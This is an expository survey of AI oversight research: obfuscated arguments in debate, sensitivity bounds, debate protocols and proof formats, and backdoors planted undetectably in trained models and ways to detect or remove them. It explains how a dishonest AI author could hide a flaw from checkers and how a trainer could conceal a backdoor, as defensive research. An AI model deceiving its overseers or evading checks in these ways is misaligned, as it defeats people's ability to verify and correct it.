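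The flaw is less well hidden in another respect, though. In the standard setting, d grows only logarithmically with the input size, so the whole tree has polynomial size. A checker could ask about every statement in polynomial time and find the flaw. The flaw is undetectable only to a checker who can ask about far fewer than ρ^d statements. That limit matters when humans do the checking, since few organisations could pay for 951,000 human judgments to check one argument.

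An author also can't decide what the judge will think. The theorem compares two possible sets of answers, but a real author has to find a false conclusion that they can split into parts without the false parts standing out. The physics debates suggest that people can sometimes do this.

### When the bound does not apply

The bound requires every bottom statement to be a different question. Li and colleagues point out that if all 99 parts of a conjunction depended on the same question, one judgment would settle them all. Real arguments often reuse a dataset or a source, so a checker who notices this may need far fewer than ρ^d judgments.

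It also assumes that any combination of answers is possible. The primality argument violates this assumption because every answer is about the same number, which rules out most combinations. With ρ = 8, a checker who knew no arithmetic would have to examine almost all the intervals, but one who uses Fermat's theorem can reject the conclusion without examining any.

For the same reason, a conclusion doesn't necessarily take a lot of work to check just because one argument for it is sensitive. The theorem concerns one fixed tree, and a different argument for the same conclusion may have a lower ρ.

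The most important assumption is that the judge is an oracle, so a checker can learn its answers only by asking. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a checker could do much better without this assumption. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, its answers constrain one another so tightly that the checker needs only one query, even if the conclusion depends on every answer. This guarantee holds against an author with limited computing power. Databases can be converted into this form, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that human judgment could be, since someone would essentially have to read the code that produces it.

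Other impossibility results support the same conclusion for oracles with no such structure. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no system of short proofs can cover all computations that consult a random oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition for a closely related result by the same three researchers, which is that when an output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier would have to check them all.

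Even a low ρ helps only if the author can't predict where the checker will look. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) considers written proofs that anyone can check with a fixed procedure and a short public random string. It proves that such proofs cannot substantially reduce the number of oracle queries, even for computations that tolerate some wrong answers. A dishonest author who sees the random string before choosing the claim can exploit errors that lie only where the verifier won't look. The checker in a debate avoids this by picking its subclaims after the author has committed to the answers.

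Neither theorem by Li and colleagues covers a flaw in the agreed rule. In their example, a majority of papers support a statistical assumption, but journals might tend to reject papers that find against it. Every paper in the majority could then be sound even if the assumption were wrong, and the opponent would never find a false subclaim by sampling them. Li and colleagues require a rule that people can easily verify, and let it reject decompositions that are hard to assess.

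### How many real arguments are long conjunctions?

Nobody has measured this. Barnes and Christiano describe the honest arguments in the physics debates as "relatively conjunctive". Mathematical proofs are conjunctions by design, since every step has to be right. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract and a person who has to verify that every passage is correct. If one bad clause makes the contract unacceptable, ρ equals the number of passages.

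Safety arguments for AI systems can take this form too. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) list several conditions their case needs, including good human input and a debate method that avoids obfuscated arguments. That method relies on the assumption that arguments are not too sensitive.

An argument with a short conjunction near the top is still practical to check, because the sensitivities of the levels multiply. Suppose a social science paper depends on five things all being right, such as its data and its code, and the support for each comes from two further levels of two-thirds majorities. A single run would then catch a lie with probability at least 1/(5 × 4 × 4) = 1/80. Checking becomes impractical when every level has long conjunctions.

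Authors may also be able to restructure their arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, argued that with enough independent pieces of evidence, an author can build a stable argument by using majority votes to correct errors. They left open whether most questions have such arguments in practice, and whether a human judge could tell that the pieces of evidence are independent. Their argument also relied on a definition of stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. Under the new definition, which corresponds to fractional block sensitivity, the benefit of extra evidence depends on where it goes.

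Collecting more opinions on each step does not help with a conjunction. If 99 subclaims must all hold and a majority of 11 people decides each one, ρ rises from 99 to 181.5, counted in individual opinions. A false subclaim can still be any of the 99, and now up to five of the 11 people asked about it may wrongly call it true. Splitting the argument into separate lines does help. If the author arranges the 99 subclaims into three lines of 33, and the conclusion needs only two complete lines, ρ falls to 49.5. With 11 lines of nine, of which six must hold, it falls to 16.5. Barnes thought independent lines of evidence might have helped the honest physics debaters, but those lines would therefore also have needed to be short.

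### The cost of rejecting sensitive arguments

Honest mistakes alone are a good reason to distrust a long conjunction of human judgments. A judge who makes independent random mistakes on 1 percent of questions would get all 99 parts of a true conjunction right only 37 percent of the time. In a majority vote where 66 of 99 subclaims are true, the same error rate would almost never change the result. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that an output is not very meaningful if a few wrong human answers would change it.

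Random mistakes by the judge also affect the debate itself, because Li and colleagues treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. With a 1 percent error rate, an honest author would lose about three of 300 runs, so a single loss would no longer prove that the author lied. The checker would have to compare how often authors lose. That may be feasible when a lie makes the author lose at least one run in 64. In the three-level conjunction, a lie might make the author lose only one run in 970,299, which the judge's mistakes would obscure.

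Still, a limit on ρ also rejects correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that both debaters may know the right answer and yet have only sensitive arguments for it. Their method rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. Whoever writes the argument needs to find only one that is sufficiently stable, but there may not be one. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a system may know what a sentence means without having a compact, stable argument for its translation.

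Barnes doesn't think rejecting sensitive arguments solves the original problem. She and Christiano had wanted to distinguish honest complicated arguments from obfuscated ones, and a checker could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. How much usefulness the checker gives up by doing this depends on how often good advice comes without a stable argument. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, suggests testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The judge would not see the textbook's proof, and a dishonest debater could offer a valid proof of a different kind. Pfau says it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case.

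Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that each relevant claim will either be precise, so that its author could prove it in Lean, or rest on plenty of noisy evidence, which would suit it to debate. A long chain of expert judgments about a mechanical design fits neither description. It would fail the limit on ρ even if an experienced engineer could see at once which step was wrong. The lower bound doesn't rule out a better method for such cases, because it assumes the helper knows only what it learns from the judge. Li and colleagues leave open whether a debate could use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the author.

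## Debate rules and proof formats that deny a hidden flaw its advantage

A checker can require an author to limit ρ, and complexity theorists have found other requirements it can impose. When every step of an argument follows a written rule, these requirements defeat the fourth premise, that the checker cannot insist on a more checkable form. The premise is harder to dismiss when some steps rest on a human judgment or an experiment. The methods researchers have proposed for such arguments all need a further assumption, such as that the opponent is honest, that the conclusion holds even if a few answers are wrong, or that whoever supplies the judgments can be trusted.

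### Proofs that spread an error everywhere

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is encoded so that one false step produces many visible faults. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the main theorem, which covers any problem whose solutions a checker can verify in polynomial time. The proof's author can efficiently encode a solution so that reading three randomly chosen bits is enough for a meaningful test. Repeating the test makes the chance of missing an error as small as the checker likes.

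To see how the error spreads in a simplified version, suppose the author's record of a computation is a string of bits, and the rules of the computation are 1,000 equations. Each equation specifies whether a certain group of bits must contain an odd or an even number of ones. A single wrong step might break only one equation, and a checker who tests a few of them would almost certainly miss it. Instead, the checker tosses a coin for each equation and adds together the equations whose coins come up heads. The sum is another equation of the same kind. If at least one of the original equations is broken, the sum is broken with probability one half. A checker who tests twenty such sums, each with new coin tosses, will miss the error less than once in a million times.

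Each sum may involve thousands of bits, so the author also has to supply a table of answers for every possible group, and the checker looks up one entry per sum. To check that the entries all describe the same record, it picks two groups at random and tests whether their answers agree with the entry for the bits in exactly one of them. For a real computation this table would be impossibly long, and the rules would also have to multiply bits together. The PCP theorem shows that an encoding of polynomial length can achieve the same effect.

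Guan, Kalai and colleagues note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that blockchains already use compact proofs that grew out of this work. So when a computation has fully formal rules, a checker can demand a format that exposes any false step. But the format only proves that the author followed the rules. An honest author who generates a random graph with a million vertices still has no short proof that it lacks a clique of 200, and so has nothing to encode in that format.

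The method also fails when a step calls an oracle. Suppose an argument depends on a lawyer's judgment that clause 14 of a contract is enforceable. The author can encode a record that the lawyer answered yes, and the checker can confirm that the rest of the argument follows from that record, but no equation connects the record to what the lawyer would actually answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations with access to an arbitrary oracle. If the contract depends on 1,000 such judgments and any one of them could invalidate it, the checker must ask the lawyer all 1,000 questions.

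### Debate and the cost of being honest

Debate works with an oracle because it adds a second AI system that gains by exposing the first one's errors. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides who gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

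One example is counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The debater must divide the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of the debater's two figures must be wrong. The opponent points out a wrong figure, the debater divides that half again, and after about 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether one number is prime.

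The opponent, however, has to know how many primes there are in each range that comes up. That is easy below a million, but for 300-bit numbers the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^150 steps. The liar doesn't need to know the true counts, because any set of counts that adds up to the false total will do. The 2018 proof avoids this problem by allowing the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for what AI systems might do. An opponent with realistic computing power is in the same position as the opponent in the factoring debate, who knows that some interval contains a factor but not which one.

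"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with a judge that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The agents could not lie about a pixel, and a digit leaves little room for an obfuscated argument, so the result is weak evidence about harder subjects.

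### Writing the whole argument out

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which removed the honest side's need for unlimited computing power. The honest side needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest side with no computing limit. One debater writes out the argument in steps that a human could judge, the other points to a step it considers false, and the human rules on that step. In the simplest setting, where the human always answers the same question in the same way, a computation with T steps takes the debaters about T log T steps. The human answers a constant number of questions, however long the argument is.

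This format defeats the false proof that RSA-2048 is prime, because the full version would have to list about 10^308 trial divisions. It can also handle long conjunctions, which a limit on ρ would exclude. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent can predict how the human would judge any step, so for a three-level conjunction of 99 subclaims, it goes through all 970,299 statements itself and asks for a ruling on one. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' theorem, under which the same conjunction needs about 951,000 human judgments, because the theorem assumes that the opponent cannot predict those judgments at the start and has to question the human too. Doubly-efficient debate is therefore only as reliable as the honest model's predictions of human judgment.

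The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is how much the model must write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. Under these rules, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Ordinary debate would let the reviewer ask about one function and ignore the rest. A model that reaches a sound conclusion by intuition, and cannot spell out the steps, could not use doubly-efficient debate.

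### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, still checks only a short path through a long argument, but it no longer requires the opponent, called the estimator, to find the flaw. The prover makes the argument and breaks its claims into subclaims. The estimator only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. If the prover disagrees with a probability, it has to show whether that probability is too high or too low.

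1. The author answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The author bets that this probability is too low or too high, or declines to bet. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities. The agreed rule determines whether the claim would then be true, which settles the bet.
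5. The author picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. After d levels, a human answers the question that remains and settles the last bet.

A bet that 60 percent is too low wins 0.4 if the claim comes out true and loses 0.6 if it comes out false, so it makes a profit on average only if the claim comes out true more than 60 percent of the time. These amounts are multiplied by a factor that sets the stakes in each round. The author also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the author's answer.

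Suppose the author defends a false claim by saying that it follows from ten subclaims, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. In the original kind of debate, the opponent would have to guess which one, with a one in ten chance of being right. Here the estimator gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true, and the author has to pick one estimate to dispute. If it bets that 90 percent is too low, it wins 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

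The estimator's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, it would give a 35 percent chance that all ten were true, and the author could exploit the mismatch with its verdict that the main claim is false. The estimator therefore assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims, in this case giving equal probability to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. If the author repeats the trick one level down, each of the 100 smaller statements has a 1/100 chance of being false. With q subclaims per claim, the chance is 1/q at the first level and 1/q² at the second.

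An author who knew where the flaw was could do better by always choosing a true subclaim and collecting 0.1. The proof rules this out by letting the estimator consult the author's strategy. If the author's choices avoid one particular subclaim, the estimator can detect this and lower its probability for that subclaim. The guarantee therefore covers an author who knows where the flaw is as well as one who has only an obfuscated argument. In practice, it requires an estimator with access to the author's abilities, such as a second copy of the same model. Chen and colleagues doubt that checkers can always count on having two models of equal ability.

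### What the theorem guarantees, and what the estimator costs

The first half of the theorem, completeness, means that an honest author can win. If the author knows the answer to every subclaim and the sensitivity is at most ρ at every step, the author can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that minimum is 1/256.

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round to protect this reward. In the example they are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the main claim is true but the estimator gives it a probability of zero, which deprives the author of the initial reward of 1/256. To avoid losing the next bet, the estimator needs subclaim probabilities that also make the claim look false. When ρ is 4, this requires an error of at least 25 percentage points on some subclaim. The author pursues the largest error, which is still at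 least 6.25 points one level down and about 1.6 points at the bottom. There the human answers, the stake is 1, and the estimator loses at least 1/64, four times the reward it withheld from the author.

Soundness means that a dishonest author cannot earn as much as an honest one. For every strategy the author uses, some estimator limits the author's average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the proportion of questions that the author answers correctly and η is a margin chosen in advance. In the example, an author that is always right can earn 1/256, while one that is right 90 percent of the time earns at most nine tenths of that, plus η. Training with this reward pushes the author towards correct answers, but it gives little protection against rare lies, since an author that lied on one question in a million would risk about a millionth of its reward.

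The estimator needs a circuit whose size is of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η², where n is the length of the question in bits, and it may consult the author at every gate. The proof builds the estimator by repeated correction. The estimates start with all 2^q combinations equally likely, and the procedure adjusts them whenever the author's strategy can distinguish them from the truth by some margin δ. This takes at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments, each covering 2^q combinations. Writing out the full list of probabilities adds another factor of 2^q, which gives 2^(3q). The factor d² arises because the rounds share the margin η.

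The table applies this formula to claims that need a majority of their subclaims, when all the subclaims are true. The values are for three levels, questions of 1,000 bits and an η equal to a tenth of the honest reward, and they leave out the constant factor.

| Subclaims per claim | ρ | Honest author's reward | Size of the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 4 × 10^10 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.095 | 10^17 |
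| 99 | 1.98 | 0.065 | 5 × 10^99 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant. This is awkward because pooling many pieces of evidence is a natural way to make an argument stable. Li and colleagues' later debate protocol handles a majority of 99 easily, since the opponent only has to pick a subclaim at random.

The construction also can't be carried out efficiently, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find it. UK AISI suspects that proofs of this kind need the exponential step, and has asked researchers either to prove that they do or to find natural assumptions that remove the step. For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the author, so that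 the author always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

### The error in the first version

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired it, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists all six as authors.

The mistake came from the definition of stability, which requires that small errors about subclaims have only small effects on the conclusion. The first version measured those errors in conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given that others are true. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own.

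The two definitions give very different results when errors are correlated. Suppose 99 studies all support a claim that needs a majority of them, and the estimator is wrong by one percentage point about each study. If it treats the studies as independent, the implied chance that 50 of them are wrong is below 10^−70, and the claim looks almost perfectly stable. But the estimator could instead assign about a 2 percent chance to a random 50 studies all being wrong, and otherwise treat none as wrong. Each marginal probability is still off by only one point, but the probability of the conclusion is off by two. Given that one study is wrong, any other is wrong half the time, so a definition that allows only small errors in conditional probabilities excludes this case. The corrected definition has to include it, because the author can dispute only one study's marginal probability at a time.

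This was an honest mistake, and it stood for about a year. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used Lean to check one of their main theorems on doubly-efficient debate. Such a check catches a conclusion that does not follow from its definitions.

### Proofs from a single author

Debate also assumes that one of the two models is truthful, which Chen and colleagues consider its most worrying assumption. In July 2026 they showed that a checker can sometimes work without an opposing model. Their main method applies to robust computations, where the output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

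The prover first lists every answer that the oracle supposedly gave, then uses methods related to PCPs to prove that the conclusion follows from the list. This proof is fully formal, so it doesn't involve the oracle. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The checker picks some of the answers at random and asks the oracle the same questions.

In the earlier three-level argument, the author claims that 66 of 99 subclaims hold at each level. A false conclusion requires at least 4,913 wrong statements out of 970,299, or about 0.5 percent. The single-author method, which needs no opponent, therefore takes about 900 human judgments of randomly sampled statements to have a 99 percent chance of including a wrong one. Li and colleagues' debate needs about 300 for the same chance, because its opponent samples only from subclaims that the author says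 are true.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest author could also wait to see which later entries the checker reads, then make up earlier entries to match. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the author send checksums of each part of the list at the start. A checksum is a short summary that the author must later prove matches the full list. Their single-query method for low-degree oracles doesn't need robustness.

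Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people. Like a limit on ρ, extra opinions on each step do not solve the problem of a long conjunction.

### Rewinding the author

A checker that controls the computer running the author's model can save the model's state and restore it later. In October 2026 Guan and colleagues used this ability to make single-author proofs more efficient. The model computes a long encoded proof but does not send it. Whenever the checker wants to read one position, it restores the model to the state it was in when it fixed the proof and asks only for that position. The model has no memory of the checker's other questions, so it can't tailor its answers to them, and the answers are as binding as if it had already handed over the whole proof.

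Cryptography is the usual way to bind an author, but it rests on unproven assumptions that AI is bringing under closer scrutiny. Rewinding, in which the checker resets the model to an earlier state, needs no such assumption and works even if the model has unlimited computing power. It fails if the model can leave itself notes in storage that the checker does not reset.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on a classifier like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle guessed a digit from six random pixels, and the computation determined whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. The number of guesses ranged from 256 to about 67 million. At every size, the checker needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. At the largest size, this was 840,000 times fewer than the computation used. The number of queries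 hardly grows with size because it depends on what share of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result. That share was typically about 31 percent, so if a result were false, 77 random samples would almost certainly include a wrong answer.

The checker ran faster than the computation itself once there were about seven million queries, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long. The author took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. In a separate test on an ordinary computation with no oracle, rewinding made the author 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock, a leading conventional proof system. This is partly because a cheating author gets only one attempt per run, whereas an author who sends a finished proof can try privately as often as it likes.

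These measurements are good evidence that the overhead is manageable for very large computations. The measurements don't establish how many useful tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues selected images on which the vote was lopsided. They also acknowledge that a checker could have estimated such a simple vote without a proof, by sampling about as many guesses. They assume that saving and restoring the model adds no overhead, which would not be true of a large model.

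### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) showed that a checker needs neither the opponent nor robustness if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature covers the question and the answer together. Anyone can verify it with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the signer's secret key. The author collects the signed answers its argument needs, then gives an ordinary formal proof that it holds validly signed answers from which the conclusion follows, so the checker never has to question the oracle.

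This works even for a conjunction of 970,299 statements, because changing a single answer would mean forging a signature. But if the oracle is a person, that person still has to judge and sign every statement. The method is more attractive when the oracle is a database or a model on trusted hardware, or when many checkers want to rely on the same judgments. The checkers all have to trust the signer, and a mistaken judgment can still carry a valid signature.

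Confidential data, the main interest of Chiesa and colleagues, can also keep a checker from demanding a safer form. Suppose a company claims that a secret molecule passes every laboratory test. To confirm a result, a partner has to submit the molecule to the laboratory, which requires learning its structure. A partner who never submits it would see exactly the same messages if the company had followed the honest procedure with invented results. Chiesa and colleagues used this reasoning to prove that, without signatures, no method can verify every computation of this kind while keeping the secret, even if the checker has more time or there is a second debater. A company that refuses to disclose its data could therefore hide a planted error, unless the laboratory signs its results.

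### If stable arguments are scarce

Prover-estimator debate and the proofs for robust computations both reject sensitive arguments. Barnes does not regard this as a solution to the original problem. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, she praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She also found the claim in the paper's title, that the method avoids obfuscation, a bit misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract now describes the method as mitigating the problem.

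Barnes hopes instead for evidence that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or for a way to tell when the debaters can quickly find a wrong subclaim. A judge could then accept some long, unstable arguments, because an honest opponent would know where to look for a flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that their method needs stability only to be useful. Even if an argument is unstable, the estimator can still prevent a dishonest author from benefiting, though some good advice is lost. If there is a stable way to break up the claim, training would reward the author for finding it. Jacob Pfau similarly argued in the comments that anyone who had feared obfuscated arguments would let falsehoods win should be reassured, since the remaining difficulty is whether honest authors can win.

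The reply is a convincing defence of caution, but even a mostly stable argument usually has a weak point. UK AISI, writing before the correction, expected most practical computations to have at least one. For example, an author may have to interpret a vague question before presenting any evidence, and if that interpretation is wrong, more evidence won't correct the answer. The 2025 theorems assumed that such points are known to everyone, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental mistakes at these points to do less harm than deliberate ones, and has asked for a proof that ruling out deliberate mistakes requires less stability. Without that proof, the interpretation of the question remains an obvious place to plant an error.

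## Hidden defects in trained models

Debate rules and proof formats test the steps of an argument, so they don't help when every step is right but the argument relies on something defective. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back, finds it accurate, and decides to use it. But the company could have built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, gets the loan approved. Only someone with the company's key can work out which change to make.

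The bank's model might be a neural network, which turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The numbers it uses, called weights, usually start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are mostly right. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoored training procedure as one that produces both a model and a key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the model classifies it the opposite way. Models from honest training form the null distribution, and models from backdoored training form the planted distribution. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient checker can tell the two kinds of model apart.

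### What the 2022 theorems prove

If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient checker can recognise by queries alone. The checker can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help it produce new ones. This result applies to networks of any structure because the backdoor is added to an existing model. The construction is not designed to hide that addition from someone who reads the weights.

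Hiding a backdoor from a checker with full access to the weights is much harder, and the theorems for this case cover only two kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, so the trainer adjusts only the output layer. The first kind uses cosine functions, a method called random Fourier features. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient checker can tell whether such a network has a backdoor, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The same lattice problems underlie plain learning with errors, which remains unbroken. The second kind uses ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. The theorem for these networks assumes that it is hard to find a few variables that explain unusually much of the variation in a dataset, and a reduction from planted clique supports that assumption.

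In both cases the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorems also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method guaranteed that no small change to an input could flip the output. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in models trained this way, any efficient test that passes the honest models will also pass backdoored models in which some small change to each input flips the output.

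### Whether the key gives its holder any power

An undetectable backdoor can still be useless. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in the lattice-based construction of 2022, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. The 2022 paper did not include a comparison between people with and without the key.

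Bogdanov and colleagues proved a theorem that includes this comparison and covers networks with many layers. It has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input values to a much smaller number, m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness of pixels.

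This backdoor does the opposite of the one in the bank example. Someone with the key can make a large change to any input while barely changing the output, which could make an image-matching system treat two different pictures as the same. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothes, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

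Even a checker with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling backdoored networks from honest ones. If a network compresses n input values to m, the checker's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million values compressed to 1,000, that is about 3 percent. The bound holds because honest networks have the same weakness. A random matrix that compresses this much almost always has some large input changes that nearly cancel out, and the trainer of a backdoored network arranges to know one. The theorem needs lattice problems to be hard only so that nobody else can find such a change.

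Bogdanov and colleagues measure the advantage the key gives by comparing the smallest difference in output that its holder can achieve with the smallest that anyone else can efficiently achieve. The ratio grows roughly like 2^(n/m) and is about 10^301 in the example. With a common setting, each later layer can divide the ratio by 100, so ten such layers would still leave about 10^281, before some much smaller corrections.

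An efficient checker can achieve an advantage of roughly 3 percent, which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If a trainer planted a new backdoor in every model, a checker would need to examine on the order of a thousand models to notice, which a bank that buys only one model cannot do.

| What the checker has | Models covered | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | All | Reversing a one-way function |
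| Weights, data and random numbers | One hidden layer with cosine functions | Worst-case lattice problems |
| Weights, data and random numbers | One hidden layer with ReLU functions | Finding a few variables that explain much of the variation |
| Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Nothing for concealment; lattice problems to keep others from finding a key |

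The last three rows do not cover ordinary language models, whose first layers change during training. Bogdanov and colleagues mention later work that uses program obfuscation to extend the 2022 results to some language models, but in that work even the honest models must contain obfuscated programs.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise an input that sets it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

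1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

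A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ. The trigger must be drawn at random after f is fixed. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that has an odd exception and "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere, and the defender could not tell which version came first.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, how well it can detect a backdoor depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the model belongs to, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The best defender's chance of failing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, up to a maximum of one half, the failure rate of guessing. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in ten million, the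 defender fails about once in 10,000 attempts, apart from a constant factor. To check an input, the defender takes a small random sample of the model's answers, which probably misses the altered ones, and uses it to predict the answer on that input. It repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the model.

The same method runs in polynomial time if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The converse is false in a setting where programs can consult a shared random function, though Christiano and colleagues concede that their example is contrived.

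Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If a tree has 1,000 endpoints and each input is a string of random bits, fewer than one input in a million needs 30 or more tests. Suppose the backdoored tree may differ from the original on at most one input in 2^60. All inputs that follow the trigger's path through both trees get the changed answer, so the two paths must contain at least 60 tests between them. The original tree almost certainly applies fewer than 30 tests to a random trigger, so the backdoored tree must apply more than 30, and the defender can detect the trigger just by counting them.

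The defender loses when the class is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it does, so that no efficient checker can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. If such obfuscators and one-way functions exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input out of 2^n, and even a defender who has both the circuit and that input can do only negligibly better than guessing. Cryptographers constructed an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions in 2021. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense.

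### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how a user might neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their method builds on program self-correction, an idea from the 1980s.

Suppose a model is trained to multiply its input by a fixed number and give the remainder after division by 101. An attacker has corrupted its answers on up to 15 percent of inputs, perhaps including 40, the one the user needs. The user picks a random number, say 73, and asks the model about 73 and 68, which add up to 40 once 101 is subtracted. If the fixed number is 7, the correct answers are 6 and 72. Their sum is 78, which is also the correct answer for 40. Each number the user asks about, taken alone, is equally likely to be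 anything from 0 to 100, so the attacker can't steer the user toward corrupted inputs. Both answers are right at least 70 percent of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Under the formal definition, the attacker's choice of where to put the errors no longer matters. For any sufficiently accurate input model, the output must be practically the same as if it had come from a clean source that the defender specified. The user can test the model's accuracy on a modest number of random examples, but must also assume that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The theorems cover only a few such patterns.

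For answers close to a linear function of n input values, the correction needs no new data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. But it can magnify small errors by a factor of 20n. With 100 input values, if a model is usually within 0.001 of the truth, its corrected answers are guaranteed only to within 2. A refined version magnifies errors less when the noise in the true data isn't malicious. The correction also works for polynomials, but it magnifies errors more.

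Another theorem gives a way to build a complete clean model when the answers come from a decision tree that uses at most about log n questions per input. This takes polynomial time, while the standard method of learning such a tree from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps. But it works only if the suspect model is wrong on at most one input in n², up to a constant factor. These theorems also require uniformly distributed inputs.

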